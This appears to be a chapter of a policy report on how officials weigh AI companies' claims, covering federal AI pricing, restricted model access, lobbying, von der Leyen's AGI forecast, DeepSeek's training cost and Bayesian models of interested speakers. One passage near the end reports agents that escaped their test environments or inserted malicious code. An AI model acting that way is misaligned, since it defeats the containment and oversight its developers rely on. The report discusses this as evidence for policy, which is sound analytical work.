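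GSA's own figures also need careful reading. GSA credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which comes to $400 in savings per employee. But an agency that would never have paid $191 per user did not save nearly that much per user by paying almost nothing. The 3.5 million figure also measures access rather than use. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over 1 million government users, a much smaller number even though it includes state and local governments.

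The low prices did give agencies a chance to compare the products themselves. The four offers together cost $2.89, so an agency with staff time to spare could have licensed all of them, given each the same fifty documents from its own files and counted the errors. It would have learned more about the products this way than from any of the four companies' sales staff.

### Access for selected customers

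Companies may limit who can buy their most capable models. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal security staff in April 2026, it was also trying to sign up customers. Axios reported that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, and that OpenAI told the audience it hoped to work with departments on the most important uses. Anthropic had included at least two federal bodies among the roughly 40 organisations that could use Mythos Preview.

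The company decides which agencies get to test the model. It has an obvious reason to prefer organisations that will use the model well and praise it, and an agency it turns away has to rely on what the company and the admitted customers choose to tell it. Test results from different agencies may also be hard to compare, because an agency with old, badly patched software will find many flaws with almost any competent tool.

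Officials might also read too much into the restriction itself. A model that only a few may use sounds powerful, and sellers often use scarcity to attract buyers, but access can be limited for other reasons. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to select partners because the Trump administration had pressed for a staggered release, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The company released it more widely in July after saying that it had the government's approval. Altman said that the government was testing new models and looking for problems, but he did not detail what OpenAI had changed as a result. In that case government testers examined the model before it reached most buyers, but an official elsewhere who heard that it had "passed" would still need to know what they had tested it for.

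Companies' incentives are strongest when a contract is at stake. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) described technology companies pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. Officials in such talks hear about risks from people whose revenue depends on how those risks are handled.

A contract can also affect what a company says about its own limits on how its AI is used. According to Marantz's account in the WNYC Studios interview, Altman said publicly that OpenAI stood with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, while privately negotiating with the Pentagon for the same contract. The two positions may be compatible, since a company can share a rival's limits and still want its customer. But a legislator who knew only the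 public statement would have had a poor idea of what OpenAI was offering the Pentagon.

### A sales claim that met a test

Officials can learn from the record of AI products sold to governments, although the best-documented cases involve much simpler systems than frontier models. Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. New York City tried them at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. The city reported 2,749 scans and 130 alarms. Twelve of the alarms were for knives, 118 were false and none was for a gun.

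A vendor could truthfully say that only 4.3% of scans produced a false alarm, while a police officer responding to the alarms would find that 91% were false. Both figures come from the same 118 false alarms, divided first by all scans and then by all alarms. They differ so much because very few passengers carry weapons, so even a low error rate among the rest produces more false alarms than true ones. The trial also could not show how many weapons the scanners missed, because nobody searched all the passengers who passed through without an alarm.

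In March 2024, before the trial began, Evolv's chief executive told investors that subways were not a good use for the product. That November the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of overstating what its scanners could do in schools. In one school, a scanner had failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled and agreed not to make unsupported claims about its products, but schools in several states had already bought the scanners.

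Defence buyers in the United States have a specialised check of this kind. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of weapons and report on them independently of the military services, which often want the programmes they are testing to survive. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. In his memo, he described some of its work as redundant and put the savings at more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but officials without engineers on staff now have fewer independent people to ask whether a product worked outside the vendor's conditions, just as the Pentagon is buying more AI.

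### Lobbying as help

Companies also lobby, often through the same people who do the selling. OpenAI reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, reported about $24 million in 2024. The filings list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on and the chambers or agencies its lobbyists contacted, but not what anyone said. They usually don't name an engineer who flies in twice a year to demonstrate a model, because staff who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying don't have to register. The totals also exclude election spending, such as contributions to Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to finance.

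In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbying is a way of helping legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, rather than an attempt to change their minds or buy their votes. They observe that lobbyists spend much of their time with such allies, which would be a waste if the aim were persuasion. In their theory, legislators lack time, staff and information, and lobbyists supply these free of charge, but only for work on the lobbyist's subject. This help leaves a legislator's opinions unchanged but lets her do more about the ones the lobbyist shares.

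The mechanism is a budget constraint like the one economists use for shoppers, with time in place of money. Suppose an aide has 40 hours a month for AI and veterans' housing, and an AI amendment takes her 20 hours to prepare while a housing amendment takes 10. She could prepare, for example, one on AI and two on housing. Now a company offers draft text and a background paper that cut the work on each AI amendment to 5 hours. She can still prepare two housing amendments, and she now has time for four on AI. Housing has no comparable sponsor, so it falls behind even though she cares about it as much as before.

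This theory explains why an office may come to depend on a company without anyone behaving badly. But it fits AI imperfectly, because it assumes that legislators know what they want. The congressional aides who told Samuel Hammond that their bosses wanted "to do something on AI" had no position. A company that writes the background paper for such an office may supply the position as well as the labour, which is closer to persuasion than to subsidy. The company also chooses which facts to include, and a legislator who already agrees with the company has little reason to look for the missing ones.

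For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about how industry might capture regulation, meaning bend it towards private interests. Nine raised "information management", in which companies influence policy through what they tell policymakers and what they withhold. More mentioned agenda-setting (15) and advocacy (13). These counts show that concern about information management is common among people who follow the subject, but they don't measure how often companies withhold something that would have changed a decision.

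A company may also argue for different positions with different audiences. Marantz said in the WNYC Studios interview that Biden administration officials described Altman urging them to regulate AI more heavily. According to thezvi's summary, the New Yorker article also describes OpenAI quietly lobbying against bills whose provisions largely matched what Altman had called for in public. A company can support a bill's aims and still have honest objections to its drafting, but a legislator who has heard the chief executive ask for regulation would do well to ask the company's lobbyists which bill they would accept.

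Officials still have good reason to meet vendors. A department can't buy a product sensibly without hearing from the people who make it, and a legislator who drafts rules without talking to developers may require something impossible. A seller's rivals are also often the best-informed critics available. If OpenAI claims that its model is the best at finding software flaws, Anthropic has the expertise and a commercial reason to dispute it.

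However, rivals correct one another only where their interests conflict. They will argue about whose model is better, whose safeguards are weaker and whose price is too high. They have much less reason to dispute a claim that helps them all, such as that agencies must adopt AI quickly or that China is about to catch up. If Altman's story about China had persuaded Washington to pay for AGI research in 2017, other American laboratories could have applied for the money too. An official who hears the same claim from four competing vendors should first ask whether any of them would gain by denying it.

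## Press coverage and executives' public statements

The claim that AI will soon match human thinking helps every AI company. Officials who never attend a company briefing still come across it in interviews, essays and news reports, and some repeat it.

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), recalled that during negotiations on the current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

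### Where the forecast came from

The speech was about the EU budget, which von der Leyen wanted to make more flexible. The EU had committed 90% of the current budget in advance and could move less than 4% of it as needs changed. She used AI as an example of how quickly events can make a plan outdated, then turned to floods and heatwaves. Her argument holds whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or 2046, because a rigid seven-year budget is poorly suited to surprises of any kind. That may be why the date stayed in the speech, since people checking a speech about budgets are likely to look hardest at the budget figures.

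The idea also appeared in the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published the month before. In it, the Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking what the forecast was based on. The Commission eventually supplied its sources and quotations, according to Combs in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. They came from three chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI companies train their models, so Huang gains from AI spending whichever company does best.

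Combs does not say which of their statements the Commission used. But by then all three men had made well-known public forecasts, and these differed. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he didn't give a year. Huang told an audience at Stanford in March 2024 that within about five years (by 2029), AI would do well on any test people could set it, but that AGI could be much further off under other definitions.

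Only Amodei's date matches the one in the speech, and 2026 was the early end of his range. If the Commission drew on his essay, it changed "could come as early as" to "we expect". Because of the "we", a listener in Brussels would reasonably have taken the forecast for the Commission's own assessment, perhaps based on scientific advice.

The disclosure records what the Commission cited when asked, which may not be what the speechwriter had read in May. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the ICCL later complained to the European Ombudsman that a Commission reply to an access request contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT. The Commission responded that its staff use AI under guidelines and always with human oversight. A link found with a chatbot can lead to a good source, but if staff looked for sources after the request arrived,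 the list would show how they defended the sentence and would not explain how they came to write it.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's answer

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), an article by two of the campaign's supporters, reports that more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed within a week. The letter calls her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". In the text quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), a Czech blog post, it dismisses the executives' claims as marketing that serves profit and ideology and lacks empirical support.

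The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, and they wanted the Commission to examine such claims more carefully and have independent scientific advice, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

The Commission did not retract the comment. A spokesperson said it was not predicting that human-level AI would arrive the next year, only "saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", as quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios.

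This defence relies on the word "approach". Something can approach human reasoning without reaching it, so the spokesperson could deny the stronger claim without contradicting the speech. But von der Leyen had named a year, and the spokesperson did not defend it. In May she could have said "faster than older forecasts suggested", which would have served her argument just as well and been much easier to support.

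The letter's strongest criticism is about sourcing. A public body whose only sources are three sellers has not checked their claims, even if the sellers turn out to be right. The word "inaccurate" is harder to justify, because the year in question had not begun. Altman profits from the forecast, which is a reason to look for other evidence but doesn't make the forecast false.

Shrishak and Birhane argue that such talk also costs taxpayers money. They cite the Commission's in-house chatbot, estimated to cost about €7 million over three years, and the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity. They don't show that either project depended on the forecast, and an office chatbot could be worth buying whether or not AI reaches human-level reasoning. Their other example is closer to the von der Leyen case. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said in a speech that machines now surpass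 humans in intelligence, offered no evidence and endorsed Huang.

Some reports about this dispute exaggerated the claim further. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) summarised von der Leyen as claiming that AI "would reach human-level reasoning by next year". A columnist at TechCentral.ie also wrote "will reach". Combs called it a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans, although von der Leyen had not used that word in the passage. A reader who knew the speech only from its critics could have thought her forecast was bolder than it was.

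### How the forecast fared

Von der Leyen's "next year" was 2026. In 2020, GPT-3 struggled to multiply three-digit numbers, but by the end of 2025 models already did better than nearly all people on some hard reasoning tests. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) lists gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a place among the world's best competitive programmers and superhuman scores on doctoral-level science questions.

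The same review lists mistakes that few adults would make. Models failed to detect a fourth stripe added to the Adidas logo and answered trick questions about everyday physics incorrectly. Claude could sometimes do hours of work that would challenge a junior software engineer, but it could not reliably run a small vending machine business. Researchers call this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier". Models tend to do best where there is plenty of clean data, as in mathematics and programming, and worse where a task is vague or depends on experience.

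The list of failures describes models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. In 2026, Mythos found the FreeBSD flaw, which skilled people had missed for 17 years. Finding it took a kind of reasoning that such people are paid to do.

Von der Leyen's forecast did fairly well if "human reasoning" means solving difficult, well-defined problems in mathematics, science and software. It was arguably too cautious, since models had come close to that before 2026 began. If the phrase means handling whatever a competent adult meets in a working week, including unfamiliar jobs with unclear goals, the forecast remains unproven. She did not say which she meant, whether the comparison was with an average person or an expert, or how reliably a model had to succeed. Without those details, no result could have proved either her or her critics wrong.

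The other half of her comparison has the same weakness, because the shift in forecasts from 2050 to 2026 is striking only if both dates refer to the same achievement. If the older forecasts were about machines that could do every human job, and the newer one was about machines that pass hard exams, part of the 24-year difference comes from predicting a different achievement.

Independent advice might not have led the Commission to dismiss the executives. Negele and colleagues, who worked mostly at research institutes and universities, reviewed about 300 documents. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and they think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. An adviser who had read that review could have given von der Leyen a definition and a range of years, which would have strengthened her case for a flexible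 budget.

Negele and colleagues also reasonably quote von der Leyen's sentence as a sign that senior policymakers now speak openly of short timelines. But a hurried reader might count governments and chief executives as two separate groups that expect AGI soon, when von der Leyen was repeating the chief executives.

News coverage can also make progress look slower than it is. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators found it disappointing and some said AI was hitting a wall. According to Negele and colleagues, its scores on several widely used benchmarks were in line with the trend. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several models in between, so each step looked small. Officials who follow AI through reports of each launch will tend to miss changes that build up over several releases.

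### DeepSeek's $6 million

The claim in the von der Leyen case was vague from the start. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a precise figure along with its limits, but many readers still misunderstood it.

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model says that training took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report says this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The calculation also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips instead of renting them.

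In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on its V3 model and trained to reason through problems step by step. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart in the United States, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Many news reports said that DeepSeek had built a rival to ChatGPT for less than $6 million, while American companies were spending billions.

That comparison contains two mistakes. The figure was for V3, not R1, and DeepSeek later reported that training R1 on top of V3 cost a further $294,000. More importantly, the comparison set the computing cost of one training run against everything that American companies spend on staff, research, data centres and failed experiments.

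President Trump spoke about DeepSeek to House Republicans in Florida the same day. He said he had been reading about a Chinese company with a cheaper method, and called its release "a wake-up call for our industries". He also thought it was good news, because American companies might now get the same results for less. Trump was right that V3 had been cheap to train, but how cheap depends on the comparison, and he could not have judged that from the figure in the news.

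Two days later Amodei gave a better comparison, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of similar standing, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek's run cost about a fifth as much, a large saving but far less than the factor of several hundred that headlines implied. Amodei argued that most of the difference was to be expected, because training costs were falling every year and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the older model. He had an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he argued in the same essay for strict controls on chip exports to China, but his own investors and staff could have contradicted the figure he gave.

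The research firm SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips during its history. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, drew on the firm's work at the end of January and publicly called the $6 million figure "highly misleading". The correction was useful, but the larger figure can also mislead because it covers chips that last for years and serve many projects besides V3.

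The choice of figure affects the case for export controls on chips. If a few million dollars' worth of computing were enough to build a leading model from scratch, the controls could hardly stop anybody. They could be more effective if a company needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth before it can do a cheap final training run. An official who had seen only the headline would have started the debate over the controls with a strong reason to abandon them.

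### Where the qualifications go

A claim often reaches an official in five stages: the technical document, the press release, the headline, the staff summary and the speech. Engineers write a system card or technical report partly for other engineers, who will complain if the conditions behind a result are missing. The press office then picks the result that makes the company look best and links to the rest. A headline writer has about ten words to describe that result. An aide with an hour condenses several articles into half a page, and she can't restore what they left out unless she has opened the original document. The speechwriter needs one sentence to support a point about something else, such as the budget.

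A qualification can get lost even if each of these people is honest and fairly careful. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each of the four handovers, it has only about a 41% chance (0.8^4) of reaching the speech. In practice, people are more likely to drop "it might take much longer" than a date or a dollar figure, because the qualification spoils a good story. They drop the conditions attached to test scores in the same way.

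The stage at which the loss happens affects who can repair it. In the DeepSeek case, an aide could have found the exclusions by reading one paragraph of a public document. Reading would not have helped her work out what von der Leyen meant by "human reasoning".

### Who gets quoted, and who checks

Reporters depend on companies for much of their AI news. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles from six British news outlets for a 2018 Oxford study, *An Industry-Led Debate?* Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

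Those figures are out of date because they predate ChatGPT, and both the industry and the number of reporters who cover it full time have grown since then. Counting sources is also a poor way to judge how a reporter treated them. A reporter may quote only Altman and rebut his claim, or quote three professors and still repeat the company's number in the first line.

Journalists have corrected companies in ways that officials could not easily have done. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person draw and play games, and to talk about it aloud in real time. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked Google how it had made the video. The company, which expected her to print its answer, confirmed that it had used still images and typed prompts. Google had disclosed in text beneath the video that it had shortened the delays and the answers, but anybody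 who only watched the video would have believed that Gemini could hold a live conversation about what it saw.

### The same executives, a different message

In September 2026 von der Leyen again based an argument on chief executives' statements, this time in the European Parliament. She said the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow work on models that help build their own successors, and concluded: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she said she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts.

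The opening of Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) makes the executives' proposal sound stronger than it was. It says that the EU president backed calls for "a pause in the development of the technology". Further down, the article says that Amodei had called on companies to slow the rate at which they advance their models, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. A minister who read only the first paragraph might prepare to negotiate a halt to development, when the executives had called for it to continue at a slower pace.

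Von der Leyen had better evidence this time. She pointed to AI agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code, and to the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company had investigated itself. Those events support the claim that companies can lose track of their models. They don't show how fast self-improving models will advance, and she still relied on the executives for that. The executives' interests are also less obvious than in 2025. Slowing down costs a company sales, but a company in the lead may lose less than its rivals if everybody slows down together. Reuters also mentions that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused both it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence, which was rather different from what their chief executives were saying.

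She did announce joint work with Canada, the UK and other partners on evaluating and verifying advanced models, which is close to what the scientists had asked for ten months earlier.

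## Why the same claims produce both hype and dismissal

Von der Leyen presented the chief executives' forecast as something "we expect", while the scientists who wrote to her called it marketing. Officials react to vendor claims with both hype and dismissal. Hype means believing more about a capability than the evidence supports, and dismissal means giving a claim no weight because of who makes it or because of a poor experience with an ordinary product. In both cases, officials misjudge how much a claim from an interested source should change their beliefs.

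### How far a company's word should move a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. To use it, an official needs a starting belief and estimates of how likely the company is to make the claim if it is true and if it is false. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning it could help a novice break into an electricity company's network. She estimates a 90% chance that the company would call the model dangerous if it was, and a 60% chance if it wasn't, because a warning also makes a product sound powerful.

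Of 100 new models like this one, 20 would be dangerous, and the company would warn about 18 of them. The other 80 would be harmless, and it would warn about 48 of those. Of the 66 warnings, 18 would be correct, so the company's warning should raise her belief that this model is dangerous from 20% to about 27%.

Suppose an independent evaluator has a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, the test would flag 18 of those and eight harmless ones, so a flagged model has about a 69% chance of being dangerous. An official prone to hype raises their estimate from 20% to 69% on the company's word alone, as if the evaluator had run its test, while one prone to dismissal keeps it at 20%.

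| What the official learns | Probability if the model is dangerous | Probability if it is harmless | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The company does not warn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| The evaluator finds danger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| The evaluator finds none | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3% |

When a company warns this freely, the absence of a warning is more informative to her than a warning, since it should lower her belief from 20% to 6%. An official who ignores everything the company says will miss this information too.

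These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for any AI company. A dismissive official should keep her belief at exactly 20% only if the company would be just as likely to warn about a harmless model as about a dangerous one. She can partly check this by looking at what the company said about its earlier models. Anthropic, for instance, called Mythos too dangerous to release publicly but had put Claude 3.5 Sonnet below its threshold for danger, so it doesn't give the same warning about every model.

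Repetition can produce hype even when an official discounts each claim correctly. If she reads or hears the same warning in a briefing, a newspaper and a staff summary and counts it three times, her probability estimate will rise to about 46%, when it should still be 27%.

Two officials can also disagree widely without either making a mistake. If one initially puts the probability at 5% and the other at 50%, the company's warning should move them to about 7% and 60%. The first might seem dismissive and the second gullible, but both gave the warning the same weight. We can't tell whether an official has believed the hype or been too dismissive without knowing her initial estimate.

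Whether the error matters depends on the decision. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 10%, so officials who estimate that probability at 20%, 27% and 69% should all take it. If it costs $5 million, the threshold is 50%, and only the official who believed the hype, at 69%, will pay for it. If it costs $2.5 million, the threshold is 25%, and the dismissive official, at 20%, will wrongly decline it.

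### What an interested speaker can still convey

In the example, the official knew how often the company would warn. In reality, the company chooses what to say with her likely reaction in mind. Economists have studied this problem under several assumptions about what the speaker can do.

The simplest explanation is that a strong claim is as easy to make as a weak one, and nobody can check either. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of an employer who asks job applicants how good they are. Everyone says "good", so the employer learns nothing. But *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such claims can convey some information when the two sides' interests differ only moderately.

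Suppose a model's true danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number, but the official doesn't. She sets the strictness of a rule on the same scale and wants it to match the danger. The company wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because strict rules hurt its smaller rivals more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and its own ideal.

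If the official took the company's figures at face value, a company with a model at 0.5 would report 0.6. Once she learned to subtract 0.1, the company would add 0.2, and soon the figures would mean nothing. However, she can still learn something from two vague messages. The company says "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. She sets the rule at the middle of the range reported, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so either message suits it equally. Below 0.3 it prefers the rule that follows "low", and above 0.3 the one that follows "high", so it has no reason to lie.

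No scheme with three messages works at this level of bias. Three messages would work if the company wanted the rule only 0.05 stricter, and at 0.25 or more no message would convey anything. So an official can learn more from a company whose interests are closer to hers, and she should trust its broad categories more than precise figures that nobody can check.

The model has another stable outcome, in which the official ignores everything the company says. The company then has no reason to say anything informative, so she is right to ignore it. The model assumes that she knows the size and direction of the company's bias. This is a strong assumption about AI companies, because their bias changes with the audience.

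#### Silence about a result that exists

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with talk in which speakers can say anything, true or not. The assumption in the 1981 papers fits a test result that an outsider can verify.

Suppose companies take a safety test scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better and every score is equally likely. If officials assume that companies that publish nothing average 50, any company that scored above 50 gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average 25, so a company that scored 40 now gains by publishing too. This continues until only the company with the worst score has nothing to gain. Officials should therefore treat silence about a checkable result as a bad sign.

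But the argument fails if she doesn't know the result exists. Suppose she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the company ran the test. She can't assume the worst about a silent company, because it may have nothing to publish. If she reasons correctly, companies with scores below about 41 will stay silent, and she will estimate a score of about 41 for every silent company, including one that scored 5. If she is 90% sure the company ran the test, the cut-off falls to about 24. If she has never thought that such a test might exist, she learns nothing from silence.

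An official without technical staff can therefore learn a lot by asking a company whether it has run a particular test, even if the company won't share the result. But the theory assumes that publishing itself does a company no harm, so silence is weaker evidence when the company has trade secrets or security to protect.

Meeting more companies doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that when disclosing proof takes money or effort, an additional speaker can leave the listener worse off, because each speaker has less reason to disclose if others may do so. Better outside information can have the same effect. For example, a company might publish less of its own testing if it expects the UK AI Security Institute to publish something similar.

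#### Choosing the test

A company can also persuade an official while reporting every result honestly, if it chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge gains equally from convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report all the findings.

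The same numbers apply to a company that wants an agency to buy its model. The official thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is good enough, and she will buy if that rises to 50%. With a perfect test, the company would make the sale 30% of the time. Instead it designs a demonstration that every good model and three in seven inadequate ones would pass. Out of 100 models, 30 good ones and 30 inadequate ones would pass, so a pass raises her estimate to exactly 50% and she buys. The company makes the sale 60% of the time without lying.

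The official knows how the demonstration works and draws the correct conclusion from it, but it doesn't make her decisions more accurate. Without it, she would refuse every model and be right 70% of the time. A perfect test would raise that to 100%, but this demonstration leaves it at 70%, because she is right about all 40 models that fail and only half of the 60 that pass.

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" has to choose an investigation in advance and report whatever it finds. A company that rehearses a demonstration and shows only the successes is not held to those rules, so an official should give its demonstration even less weight than the prosecutor's report.

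### How policymakers revise their beliefs in experiments

In an overview of formal models of persuasion, Little (2023) explains that they usually assume a fully rational listener, who understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. Researchers have measured ways in which real policymakers depart from this, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people recruited through World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About 21% were policymakers, 40% were practitioners such as aid agency staff, and the rest were researchers. Participants estimated how much a cash transfer or school meals programme would raise school enrolment by assigning probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then saw invented results from two studies, set at random above or below their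 own estimate, and gave a new estimate. Some saw results with wide confidence intervals, which indicate imprecision, while others saw narrow intervals or none.

Vivalt and Coville then calculated how much weight each participant had given the new results. A weight of zero meant keeping the old estimate, and a weight of one meant replacing it with the new figure. The weights varied widely but clustered around zero, which resembles dismissal, and one, which resembles hype. Some of this pattern may come from the exercise itself, because participants entered their probabilities with sliders and only 55% of the weights fell between zero and one.

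Participants tended to give more weight to results that showed a larger effect than they had expected, although this finding was weaker when the analysis included only weights between zero and one. They also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, but that finding was noisier still. In a simulation based on these biases, someone who had seen six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while a perfect Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. She would also be too confident, with a 95% confidence range 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the Bayesian.

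Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they said they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups updated their beliefs. Their sample included only about 84 policymakers, so they could have missed a modest difference.

People responded better to information about precision when it came as a sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval, so an official in a briefing may understand "it worked in three of 40 attempts" better than a percentage with a margin of error. Experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), also showed that mayors valued studies with larger samples more. The mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them,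 so politicians don't simply ignore evidence.

Who makes a claim also affects how officials judge it. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes. On average, they would accept a programme whose estimated effect on enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. Most such programmes have a total effect smaller than that. Giving the expert this much weight may be sensible, because a local expert may know why a programme would fail in a particular district. An official who treats a company's engineer like that local expert will give her recommendation similar extra weight, even though the engineer works for the seller.

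None of these studies gave participants information from a seller, so they show how policymakers handle evidence in general, but not whether policymakers discount a vendor's claims correctly.

#### Knowing a little about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects trust in it, using an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had a few seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

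People least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The figure peaked at 29% for those with moderate familiarity and fell to 22% for the most familiar. A broader index of knowledge, familiarity and experience showed a similar pattern, rising from 20% to 25% and then falling to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

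If the same pattern applied to officials, the ones most prone to hype would be those who have used a chatbot and read some news coverage, like many of the legislators García Martínez met. But the experiment tested members of the public, and it measured whether they took an AI's advice about aircraft, which is different from trusting a company's statement about its AI. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

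In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. But they rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%.

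The cadets were less gullible than the public but no better at accepting good advice, so training officials to resist hype may not reduce dismissal. The comparison has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The measure of rejection also counts people who kept their first answer because they were sure of it.

Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often with the first description, but it made little difference to members of the public of similar age. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets couldn't have known that, and outside an experiment testing usually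 improves a product. An official who hears a vendor call its model "extensively tested" is in a similar position, and may give the phrase weight before finding out what the tests were.

### A recipe, a launch and a change of mind

A parliamentary staffer in Britain told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She says this view is relatively common among the people she briefs.

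The staffer's experience was evidence about ChatGPT as a cooking aid, but it was almost no evidence about whether a frontier model can find software flaws. A chatbot is about as likely to give a dull recipe if the most capable models are dangerous as if they are not. The staffer became less convinced of the danger, but by Bayes' rule the recipe gave almost no reason to.

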